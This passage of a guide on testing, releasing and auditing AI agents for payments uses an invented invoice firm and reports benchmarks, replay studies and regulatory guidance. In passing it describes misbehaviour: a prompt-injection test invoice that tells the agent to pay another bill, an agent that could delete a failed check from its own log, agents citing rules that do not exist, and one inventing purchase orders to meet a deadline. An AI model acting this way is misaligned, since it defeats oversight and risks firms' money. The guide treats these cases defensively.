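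The claims about running-time limits and tested backups have the weakest support. More sources support the claim about kill switches, but a bank that is "reviewing" a switch may not have one that works. The sources said no such incidents had affected a bank so far.

A limit on running time would stop an agent that keeps retrying or making new plans. If the invoice agent normally takes two minutes per invoice, the firm could end any run after ten minutes. The software should check the time before it submits a payment, so that it does not end a run between sending the request and saving the bank's reply.

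The kill switch also has to cover programs the agent has started. If the agent scheduled a script to submit payments at midnight, stopping the agent at 6 p.m. would not stop the script unless the script used the credential the firm revoked.

The invented firm can pause its work for longer than a bank can pause fraud detection, but it should still test its backup. It could switch the agent off for one working day each quarter and count the invoices left over. If 200 are left instead of the expected 54, the firm needs a better script or more clerks before the next real outage.

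## Testing an agent before and after release

Switching the agent off for a day tests the invented firm's backup, but the firm also has to test the agent before letting it pay real suppliers. A high score on a public benchmark is not enough, because the benchmark used different documents and tools from the firm's, and usually a different harness.

### Testing the whole system

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, a July 2026 position paper from Prometeia, a company that has validated AI systems at financial institutions, argues that no firm should approve a financial agent on benchmark scores alone. It asks for evidence in five areas. For the invoice agent, these could lead to the following questions:

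- **Data:** Do the test invoices resemble the ones that suppliers actually send?
- **Model design:** Does the agent need a language model at every step, or would code do?
- **Performance:** How often does it pay the wrong amount, and on which kinds of invoice?
- **Use and governance:** Who may change the agent, and who watches it after release?
- **IT implementation:** What happens on the busiest day of the month, or when the bank is slow?

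The paper lists situations that an agent should face before approval, and the table applies several of them to invoices. The paper reports no experiments and sets no pass marks, so a firm has to choose its own marks.

| Kind of case | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 40 boxes billed, 40 received | The agent pays €2,000 |
| Ambiguous | The invoice fits two open orders | The agent asks a clerk which one applies |
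| Conflicting evidence | 40 boxes billed, 38 received | It looks for a second receipt, then proposes €1,900 |
| Permission limit | A €12,000 invoice without an approval record | The payment software refuses the request |
| Tool failure | The bank's reply never arrives | The harness resends the request with the same key |
| Hostile | The invoice contains an instruction to pay another bill | The agent pays only the invoice |

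The firm should report each row separately, because a good average can hide a weak result in one row. On CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80% of the basic tasks on all three attempts, but only 46% of the tasks with ambiguous requests.

The test should also cover the trace, since an agent can make a correct payment even after skipping a check. Some benchmarks compare only the final state of a database with the correct one. That makes grading fast and objective, but an agent that refunds a customer without the required confirmation can still pass.

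Finally, the answer key may be wrong. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a widely used benchmark have known faults, such as incorrect answers or contradictory policies. The firm can reduce this risk by having two clerks separately work out the correct result for each test invoice.

### QuantHarness: gates for a trading strategy

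The same principle can apply while an agent is still working. Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Before Profitable*, present QuantHarness, a harness for agents that turn a written request into a trading strategy. The strategy has to pass a series of gates:

1. The agent writes down its interpretation of the request, including its assumptions, and turns this into a specification of the trading rules.
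2. It matches every rule to data that exists. If the request needs prices by the minute and only daily prices are available, the gap stays open and the agent may not guess.
3. It plans the calculation and writes the code.
4. Software checks that the code is complete, uses the agreed data and produces output in the agreed form.
5. A backtest runs the strategy on past prices. High returns cannot make up for a failed check.
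6. A reviewing component, the Judge, recommends accepting the strategy, returning to an earlier stage or giving up. Code checks the supporting evidence before the recommendation takes effect.
7. The harness freezes the accepted version.

Mao and colleagues compared QuantHarness with four general coding agents on 97 tasks. All five systems used GPT-5.5. A task counted as a success only if the strategy ran, met the request and left evidence that the required behaviour had occurred.

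| System | Strategy ran | Task succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| QuantHarness | 96 of 97 | 88 of 97 (90.7%) |
| SWE-agent | 91 | 82 (84.5%) |
| Codex CLI | 89 | 79 (81.4%) |
| Aider | 92 | 77 (79.4%) |
| OpenHands | 82 | 72 (74.2%) |

With every system, some strategies ran but did not meet the full standard. Aider had 15 of these, and a firm that tested only whether the code runs would have approved them all.

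QuantHarness leads SWE-agent by six tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. The same researchers built both the harness and the benchmark. The tasks covered only clearly specified rules for buying Chinese shares, and language models judged whether each strategy met its request.

In one of QuantHarness's own failures, a strategy was supposed to hold cash whenever no stock passed its filters. The code contained this rule, but the run provided no evidence that it worked. Similarly, an invoice agent's rule for missing receipts remains untested unless a test invoice has no receipt.

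The researchers also switched off individual controls on 30 tasks. When the harness limited the agent to the tools for its current stage and checked each call, all 30 runs finished correctly, compared with 23 without these controls. Filtering out outdated information made less difference: 25 first versions were correct with the filter and 23 without it.

In another test, they swapped the strategy for another after the Judge approved it but before the harness froze it. An identity check caught all 14 swaps, and without the check all 14 went through. A payments department needs the same check between a clerk's approval and the payment.

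The main comparison gives one result per task for each system. It therefore cannot show whether QuantHarness would succeed at the same task tomorrow.

### Success every time: pass^k

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, a measure of reliability defined as the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate attempts. The benchmark simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation varies between attempts while the correct result stays the same.

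If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

(c choose k) / (n choose k),

the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. Suppose the invoice agent gets one test invoice right in 8 of 10 attempts. There are 210 ways to pick four of the ten attempts, and 70 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 70 / 210 ≈ 33%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

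Pass^k can fall far below the ordinary success rate. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

Three agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores:

| Agent | Average success | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, 80% of the time on the rest | 90% | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 58% |
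| Always succeeds on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

All three agents have about a 43% chance of getting eight different, randomly chosen invoices right. Pass^8 also shows whether an agent's failures are predictable. If the agent never succeeds on invoices in a foreign currency, the firm can send those to a clerk and let the agent do the rest. The firm cannot do this if the agent fails at random on one invoice in ten, and one pass on a test invoice then does little to predict the result of the next attempt.

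GPT-4o was in between. If it had been equally likely to fail on every shop task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%.

Developers sometimes report pass@k instead, which is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. This suits work such as programming, where someone can test several versions and keep the best. It is the wrong measure for payments, because a firm cannot send several and then choose which one counts.

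### Results on banking and analyst tasks

The closest current benchmark to a bank's customer service is τ-Banking, which Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) present in *τ-Knowledge*. It has 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a transaction. The agent receives no business rules in advance and has to find them among 698 documents. Tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. Code grades all but one of the tasks, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026).

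Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a post from the company that developed the benchmark, reports results for four attempts per task. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) reports results for five attempts at each of 80 questions about spreadsheets and documents, including financial models.

| Test | Model | Average attempt | Every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Banking, four attempts | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
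| τ-Banking, four attempts | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| AA-AnalystAgent, five attempts | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| AA-AnalystAgent, five attempts | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| AA-AnalystAgent, five attempts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same average on the analyst questions but differed by 13 points on consistency. Gemini solved 81% of the questions at least once, but for about half of those, a single test could have shown either a success or a failure.

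Models have improved since. As of 1 December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led with 51.3% on the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Artificial Analysis' own run of the banking tasks, closely followed by Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. This score is an average rather than pass^k, and the setup may differ from Sierra's.

The invoice agent has an easier job than these agents because its rules are in its mandate and it repeats the same eight steps, so the firm should not expect it to fail half the time. The firm should still expect the agent's pass^k to be lower than its average success rate.

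The banking results also show why a test should include the harness. GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% when it searched the documents with shell commands and 24.7% when it used a search engine that matches meaning. But it was more consistent with the search engine, where Shi and colleagues report a pass^4 of 13.4%. Sierra reports 9.3% for shell commands, alongside the 25.5% score. A firm that chose by average score would therefore have picked the less reliable setup.

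### How many test cases are enough

If an agent fails each trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3 / n. After n trials without a failure, the firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 / n. It uses the same rule for audits.

| Clean trials | Failure rate below | Invoices a month at that rate |
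|---|---|---|
| 107 | 2.8% | 280 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The 107 in the first row is the number of legitimate cases in FinVault, which is large for a test of financial agents. A perfect result on 107 invoices would still be weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that fails on 1% of invoices has a 34% chance of getting all 107 right.

The limit rises to about 4.7 / n with one failure and about 6.3 / n with two. To show a failure rate below 0.1% despite one failure, the firm needs about 4,700 trials, compared with 3,000 if there are no failures.

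Testing an agent repeatedly on the same invoices does not replace testing it on different ones. If the agent processes 300 invoices ten times each without a mistake, the firm has 3,000 correct runs but only 300 independent cases. The firm knows that the agent handles those 300 consistently, but more than 0.1% of all invoices could still be of a kind that the agent always gets wrong.

The firm must also restart its count of clean trials after a repair. Suppose the agent fails on invoice 2,000, a developer changes the prompt, and the next 1,000 invoices are clean. The firm has 1,000 clean trials of the new version, not 2,999. The developer should not see the invoices used to decide on release, because they could easily write a prompt that works only on those invoices. QuantHarness applies this rule to strategies that it tunes on past prices. It tests the chosen version once on a separate period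 and does not use the result for further tuning.

Demanding a perfect result can reject a good system. The firm's checker misses eight faulty invoices in 10,000, a rate of 0.08%. This is below 0.1%, but the chance of 3,000 clean trials is only

0.9992³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9%.

The firm therefore has to run more trials, or accept a less strict limit and allow a few failures.

Most of the expense of testing is in establishing the correct answers, which would take a clerk 250 hours for 3,000 invoices at five minutes each. Running the agent on them is cheaper. GPT-5.5 cost $1.15 per question in the analyst test, and at that price 3,000 invoices would cost $3,450. The firm can reuse the answers to test later versions of the agent.

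### Weighting failures by loss

A failure rate treats a €20 overpayment and a lost €10,000 payment alike. Suppose the firm tests two agents on 1,000 invoices each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 10 | 1 |
| Loss per failure | €20 | €10,000 |
| Average loss per invoice | €0.20 | €10 |
| Loss on 10,000 invoices | €2,000 | €100,000 |

Agent B fails a tenth as often but would cost 50 times as much. The €100,000 figure is uncertain because it is based on a single failure, so the firm should test more large invoices before choosing an agent.

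A random sample contains few large invoices. Suppose 1% of the firm's invoices, or 100 a month, are for amounts just below the €10,000 limit. A sample of 3,000 would contain about 30 of them. If the agent handles the whole sample correctly, its failure rate on these large invoices could still be as high as 10%, or ten wrong payments a month worth about €100,000. The possible loss on the other 9,900 invoices would be at most about €20,000 a month.

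The firm can instead test 600 large invoices. If there are no failures, the failure rate on large invoices is below 0.5%, and the possible loss falls from €100,000 to €5,000 a month. Because the test overrepresents large invoices, the firm must report results for the two groups separately or weight them by their real shares.

### Releasing the agent in stages

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* recommends shadow mode and canary releases for workflows where mistakes matter most. In shadow mode, the agent processes real cases without acting on them. In a canary release, it acts on a small share of cases before it handles the rest. The invented firm could combine both methods with a test on past invoices. For this firm, a failure is a wrong payment that no check flags.

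| Stage | What the agent does | Most it can lose in a day | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay | Processes 3,000 past invoices with simulated tools | Nothing | At most 5 failures |
| 2. Shadow | Processes a month's new invoices while clerks pay them | Nothing | At most 12 failures in 10,000 |
| 3. Small limits | Makes 50 payments a day of up to €1,000 each | €50,000 | At most 2 failures in 1,000 |
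| 4. Wider limits | Makes 200 payments a day of up to €5,000 each, €300,000 in total | €300,000 | At most 6 failures in 4,000 |
| 5. Full limits | Makes 500 payments a day of up to €10,000 each, €1.2 million in total | €1.2 million | |

A system with a failure rate of 0.08% would meet each condition about 95% of the time. One with a rate of 0.3% would almost certainly fail in the shadow month. The firm should set these numbers before the test starts, because a sixth failure is tempting to excuse once the project is behind schedule.

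**Replay** of past invoices is fast, but the agent must see only what was available on the day it would have paid. If the records already contain the supplier's later complaint about an overpayment, the agent can find the error by reading the complaint. Past invoices also include few attacks or bank outages, so the firm has to add test cases for both.

**Shadow mode** tests the agent on current work alongside a clerk. The agent should have no payment credential, because it might not follow an instruction not to pay. When the agent and the clerk disagree, a second clerk should decide who was right. The firm should also check a random sample of cases where they agree, since both may have misread the same delivery note.

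The agent's decisions have no consequences in shadow mode, so the test cannot show how the agent handles a supplier's answer to its question or a lost reply from the bank. Those situations first occur naturally in the third stage, when a mistake can cost at most €1,000 per payment.

The firm also needs conditions for moving back:

- **A payment to an account not on file:** full stop, as in the fallback plan.
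- **More than 27 flagged invoices in a day, twice the usual number:** back to small limits until someone has found the cause.
- **Four or more wrong payments in a monthly audit of 1,000:** back to shadow mode.

The audit condition, four or more failures among 1,000 random payments, would cause a false alarm in fewer than 1% of months if the failure rate were still 0.08%. If the rate had risen to 0.5%, the audit would detect the rise in the first month about 73% of the time. The audit takes a clerk 83 hours a month. The daily count of flags is a useful addition because it gives a warning within hours.

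### What forces a retest

These results apply only to the version of the agent that was tested. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* treats a new model, prompt template, tool description, search method or guardrail as a controlled change that requires new tests. A newer model may score higher on benchmarks but refuse more requests, use tools less reliably or cost more.

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
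|---|---|---|
| New model | Any part of the agent's behaviour may change | Everything, followed by a new shadow period |
| Reworded instructions | A rule gains or loses weight, as with the fee sentence in DX Terminal Pro | Normal and ambiguous cases |
| New or changed tool | The agent can do something that nobody classified | Permission limits and hostile cases |
| New search method | The agent finds other receipts, or finds them less consistently | Conflicting evidence, with repeated attempts |
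| Higher payment limit | The same failure costs more | Large invoices, then the release stages from small limits |

The old and new versions of an agent should process the same invoices so the firm can see which results changed. Suppose the new version corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes on 1,000 invoices but makes three new ones. It makes fewer mistakes overall, but the firm should not release it if the three new ones are payments for goods that never arrived.

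The firm can locate the cause of a new mistake by replacing the output of one part of the system with a known correct result. For example, if the agent paid the wrong amount, the firm can run it again with the right receipt supplied directly. If the agent then succeeds, the fault is in the search. Shi and colleagues did this for the banking tasks. Supplying all the necessary documents raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 24.7% to 39.7%. Better search could therefore prevent some failures, but the agent still failed most tasks even when it had the right documents.

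Some changes come without notice, for example when a provider updates a model under the same name. The firm should ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one. It can also run the agent on the same 100 test invoices every night. An agent that usually gets one wrong would get six or more wrong by chance less than once in 1,000 nights, so if this happens, the firm should return the agent to small limits before the morning's payments.

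## Keeping records and answering supervisors

A nightly test can show that the agent has changed, but not why it made a particular payment six months ago. Suppose an auditor asks the example firm why it paid the supplier €1,900 for the 38 boxes of paper, €100 less than the supplier billed. The agent has no memory of the run and the provider may have withdrawn the model, so the firm can answer only from the trace.

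### What the trace must contain

An outsider should be able to reconstruct the payment without help from whoever built the agent. This takes seven kinds of record:

| Record | What it holds for this payment | What the auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The version in force that day, with its limits | The agent had authority to pay this supplier |
| Agent version | Model name, full prompt, tool definitions and settings | Which agent acted |
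| Data read | The invoice, order and receipt as they were at the time | The invoice billed 40 boxes and the receipt showed 38 |
| Tool calls | Every request in order, with inputs, replies, errors and retries | The agent looked for a second receipt and found none |
| Checks | The version, inputs and result of each rule | The bank details matched |
| Approvals | Who approved which payment, when and on what evidence | No approval was necessary below €10,000 |
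| Result | The bank's confirmation and the ledger entry | The supplier received €1,900 once |

The firm should save the documents themselves, not links to them. If the warehouse finds the two missing boxes a week later and corrects its receipt to 40, a link would lead the auditor to the corrected receipt, and the payment would look wrong. If the firm saved only a hash, the auditor could tell that the receipt had changed, but not what it contained before.

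An approval record must include the exact payee and amount. If it contains only a clerk's name and the word "approved", an auditor cannot rule out that the payment changed after approval.

Logs can also be wrong from the start. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, studied repeated runs of financial agents and disclosed three faults in the study's own logs:

- **Settings:** The logs listed a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models. Temperature controls how much a model's output varies, and the software had never sent this setting.
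- **Default answers:** When the software found no valid decision in a model's output, it entered one itself, such as "investigate". The logs do not distinguish these entries from the model's own decisions.
- **Overwritten results:** When decisions differed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tools' replies blank.

The second mistake could occur in the invoice agent's harness if it records "hold" whenever it cannot parse the agent's answer. The trace should therefore include both the model's raw output and the harness's interpretation of it.

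### Storing the trace out of the agent's reach

The harness should write the trace with a credential that can add records but cannot change or delete them. The agent should have no access to this credential, since an agent that can edit its own log could delete the record of a failed check.

The firm can make later changes detectable by linking the records. The hash of each record also covers the hash of the one before it:

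hash 3 = H(record 3, hash 2),

where H is the function that computes the hash. If someone alters record 2, its hash changes, and so does every later one. The firm can send the last hash of each day to its outside auditor, so that nobody at the firm can rewrite that day's records unnoticed.

This method cannot detect an action that the harness never recorded. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, a follow-up study, tested how to find such gaps. Two small models carried out 48 runs of a reconciliation task. Khatchadourian then made copies of the logs, deleted either the first tool call or all of them, and applied three checks:

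| Check | First call deleted | All calls deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The log has a valid format | 0 of 48 detected | 0 of 48 detected |
| The log contains every required tool | 24 of 48 | 24 of 48 |
| The log matches a second record, kept by the software that ran the tools | 48 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

The second record came from the same program as the first, so an action missing from both would go unnoticed. For payments, the bank statement is a more independent record. The debits from the agent's account should match the traces of completed payments, with none left over on either side.

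Storage is unlikely to be a problem. If each of the firm's 80,000 monthly steps produces 50 kilobytes of records, the total is 4 gigabytes a month. The firm needs to restrict who can read the records, because they contain suppliers' bank details.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

The trace often includes an explanation from the agent, such as "I paid €1,900 because two boxes were missing." The model generates this explanation too, and it may not describe what led the model to propose that amount. The agents in DX Terminal Pro, for example, cited rules that did not exist.

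The firm can be much surer of why its software released the payment. The policy engine allowed it because the amount was below €10,000, the order was open and the bank details matched. The trace should record the results of these checks separately from the agent's explanation.

The firm can test the explanation by changing one fact and running the agent again. For example, it could have the agent process the invoice 20 times with a receipt for 38 boxes and 20 times with a receipt for 40. If the agent proposes €1,900 just as often in both cases, the missing boxes probably did not determine the amount. The agent may have copied it from an earlier payment.

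An agent's explanation can also influence whoever reviews its work. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a second model decided whether to approve a bank customer's referral request after the offer had expired. It approved 18 of 20 requests when it could read the first agent's reasoning, and 1 of 20 when it could not.

This was a single selected task, and removing the reasoning also made the input shorter. Another reviewing model refused all 40 requests, with or without the reasoning. Li's randomised test on code likewise found no sign that an agent's closing message swayed the judges. A firm should therefore test its own checker with and without the agent's explanation before deciding what the checker sees.

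### Running the same case again

A replay repeats a run under stated conditions and compares the result with the saved record. Khatchadourian proposes a procedure for this, the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), and distinguishes two kinds of replay. In a live rerun, the agent calls the real tools again, so a change in the data can change the result. In a controlled replay, the tools return fixed replies.

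A controlled replay needs a rule for searches that were not in the original run. If the agent originally searched for "order 4711" but now searches for "paper, March", the trace contains no reply to the new search. The harness could then stop the replay and record where the two runs diverged.

The study analysed 2,957 recorded runs with seven models on two invented tasks of 50 cases each. In the compliance task, the agent decided whether to dismiss, investigate or escalate a suspicious transaction. In the data task, it decided how to handle an error in a financial record. Each model attempted each case three or eight times. These are some of the results:

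| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision every time | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 | 100% of cases | 100% |
| Compliance, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Compliance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Data errors, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3 | 94% | 70% |
| Data errors, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 26% |

Claude Sonnet 4 often reached the same decision through different sequences of tool calls. In one data case, it chose to quarantine the record in all three runs but called the tool for alerting a person in only one. In three cases, GPT-OSS used the same tools in the same order but reached different decisions.

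The number of runs affects these percentages. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the chance that all runs agree is

0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% for three runs, and 0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸ ≈ 43% for eight.

The rows with three runs therefore look better than they would with eight.

The study does not isolate the effect of tools. Granite 3.3 never called a tool and repeated its decision in every compliance case, but Qwen used tools and also repeated its decision in every case. The models also ran with different settings. The published revision leaves out several results from earlier versions, including a portfolio test with inconsistent totals, so a firm should not rely on older summaries of the study.

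The follow-up also compared what the agents entered into their tools. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran two newer models three times on each of the 100 cases. The table shows the average share of runs that matched the most common result for their case:

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, inputs and replies | 51.5% | 45.0% |

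With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33%, which means all three runs differed. The newer models therefore repeated their decisions far more reliably than their full sequences of actions.

Some of these differences are harmless, such as a reworded comment to a colleague, but others affect what the agent knows. In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the case each time. But one run worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases. A log with only tool names would have made the three runs look identical. The invoice agent could miss a second receipt in the same way, so its trace needs to include the search terms and the replies.

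### Consistent and wrong

An agent that repeats its decision may be repeating a mistake. In the reconciliation test, agents had to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more. For a difference of 2,000 cents, Granite 4.1 returned "investigate" instead of "escalate" in all three runs, which earned it a consistency score of 100%.

Khatchadourian also compared two models that decide whether a banking agent's proposed action may go ahead. Each model judged 108 constructed situations three times, choosing whether to allow the action, block it or send it for review. Written rules determined the correct answer.

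| | Model that writes out its decision | Model that picks from fixed options |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between repeated decisions | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Decisions that matched the rules | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Situations it got wrong all three times | 9 | 46 |
| Actions allowed although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

The more consistent model was wrong far more often. Some of its errors weren't dangerous because they only confused "block" with "review", and both stop the action. It also approved none of the forbidden actions, while the other model approved two. But it allowed a third of the actions with missing evidence, and a bank that chose between the models on consistency alone would have picked it.

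The firm should measure consistency and correctness separately. If the agent always reads a supplier's yearly total as the invoice amount, every replay will produce the same wrong payment, and only a comparison with the purchase order will reveal the mistake.

### Why the trace matters more than an exact replay

Suppose each of the invoice agent's eight steps repeats exactly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole run repeats is

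0.95⁸ ≈ 66%,

so about 3,400 of the month's 10,000 runs would differ somewhere in a replay. Once the provider withdraws the model, the firm cannot repeat the original run at all.

In a separate reconciliation test with the same four lookups in every case, two small models repeated their decisions and tool calls exactly in all usable cases, with eight runs each. Khatchadourian limits this finding to that workflow, but it suggests that the firm could make its agent more repeatable by letting code choose the lookups.

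The auditor can check the €1,900 payment without running the model. She can multiply 38 boxes by €50, rerun the saved version of the policy engine on the saved request, and find the debit on the bank statement. The policy engine gives the same result each time if the firm has kept its inputs.

If a replay of the agent proposes €2,000 and the trace records a different amount, the agent does not handle this kind of invoice reliably, and the firm should record this in its test results. The trace may still be accurate. Replay is more useful for testing a new version of the agent or looking for the cause of an error than for proving what happened six months ago.

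### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board published its final guidance on AI on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 practices. According to PYMNTS, four cover governance across the whole firm, and the other eight cover managing AI from introduction to retirement.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek summary of the Financial Stability Board's proposals, lists subjects including documenting how the firm uses AI, assessing the risk of each use, testing and monitoring performance, and managing dependence on outside providers. The more important, risky, autonomous, complex or hard to explain a system is, the more human oversight it needs.

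The Board strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a draft in June. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the Board's final version describes more intensive human oversight as "critical" in higher-risk uses. The final version also includes the risk-based approval triggers mentioned earlier. For the invented firm, a trigger could be a new payee or changed bank details, for example.

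In its June draft, the Board suggested adapting personnel controls to agents and treating them as "synthetic employees", according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026). It dropped this comparison from the final text and warned instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

If a manager tells a clerk to clear every invoice by Friday, the clerk will probably understand that this does not include inventing purchase orders for invoices that lack one. An agent may not understand this, which gives the firm supervising it another reason to keep it from creating purchase orders.

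The draft also noted that people cannot approve every step. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes the draft's preferred model for agents, in which people set the limits and safeguards instead of approving each decision. As the number of agents grows, other AI systems would monitor them and alert a person to unusual behaviour. This fits the evidence on routine approval, but the firm has to test the monitoring system like any other checker.

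The guidance is not binding. The Financial Stability Board described the practices in its draft as a menu and said they were not meant to create an international standard. Firms should apply them in proportion to their size and to the importance of each use. A small firm whose agent only drafts payment reminders would need to do far less than a large bank whose agent approves loans.

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected in its response to the draft that firms with a commercial interest in moving fast would choose among the practices themselves. The result could be to validate what they were already doing. This is a fair concern about firms that nobody supervises closely. For a bank, the practices may matter more than their legal status suggests, because its supervisor can base questions on them.

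### Rules and expectations in four jurisdictions

Among local rules and official expectations, four sets are especially relevant to banks and lenders:

| Jurisdiction | Text and date | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 11-7, guidance on model risk from the Federal Reserve, April 2011 | Independent testing, continued monitoring and documentation that an outsider can follow |
| European Union | AI Act, in force since August 2024 | For software that assesses people's creditworthiness: risk management, automatic logs and human oversight |
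| United Kingdom | SS1/23, a statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, in effect since May 2024 | A list of the bank's models, independent validation and a senior manager responsible for the framework |
| Singapore | Good practices from the Monetary Authority, December 2024, and draft guidelines, November 2025 | A list of AI uses, with a risk assessment and suitable controls for each |

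SR 11-7 predates language-model agents by more than a decade. A US bank should confirm with its supervisor which guidance on model risk now applies to it and whether that guidance covers agents.

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any agent that assesses whether a person can repay a loan, but not software for detecting financial fraud. The invoice agent does not assess anyone's credit, so the duties for high-risk systems would not apply to it. Those duties take effect later than the Act itself, but a lender should design its logs before then because it cannot recreate missing records afterwards.

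The British statement applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Other firms can use it as a guide. Trading firms must also meet the rules on pre-trade controls described earlier.

### Matching questions to evidence

Many of these demands lead to similar questions. The invented firm is not a bank, but it can prepare for its auditor as a bank would for a supervisor:

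| Question | Where it comes from | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the agent? | Financial Stability Board, UK | A dated approval of the mandate, signed by a named manager |
| What could go wrong, and how much could it cost? | Financial Stability Board, Singapore | The table of actions, with the largest loss for each |
| Who tested it? | US, UK | Results for the current version, checked by someone who did not build it |
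| When must a person approve? | Financial Stability Board | The triggers in code, the log of escalated payments and the clerk's results on planted errors |
| Why did this payment or loan decision happen? | Financial Stability Board, EU for credit scoring | The full trace |
| Can it withstand an attack? | Financial Stability Board | Test results for invoices with planted instructions |
| What happens if the provider fails? | Financial Stability Board | The number of invoices left over after a day without the agent |

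To answer a supervisor's questions, a firm needs records as well as written policies. For example, its log should show whether the agent asked for review whenever the listed triggers required it. If the checker flagged 270 invoices in a month but the log contains only 240 reviews, the firm has to explain the other 30. Similarly, a procedure for shutting the agent down is better evidence if the firm can also show the date and result of its last drill.

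The firm can test its records before an auditor does. Each quarter, someone who did not build the agent could pick 20 payments at random and try to reconstruct them from the traces alone. If one trace in ten lacks something essential, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

At half an hour per payment, this takes ten hours. The sample should come from the bank statement instead of the trace archive, because the archive would be missing any payment the harness never recorded.
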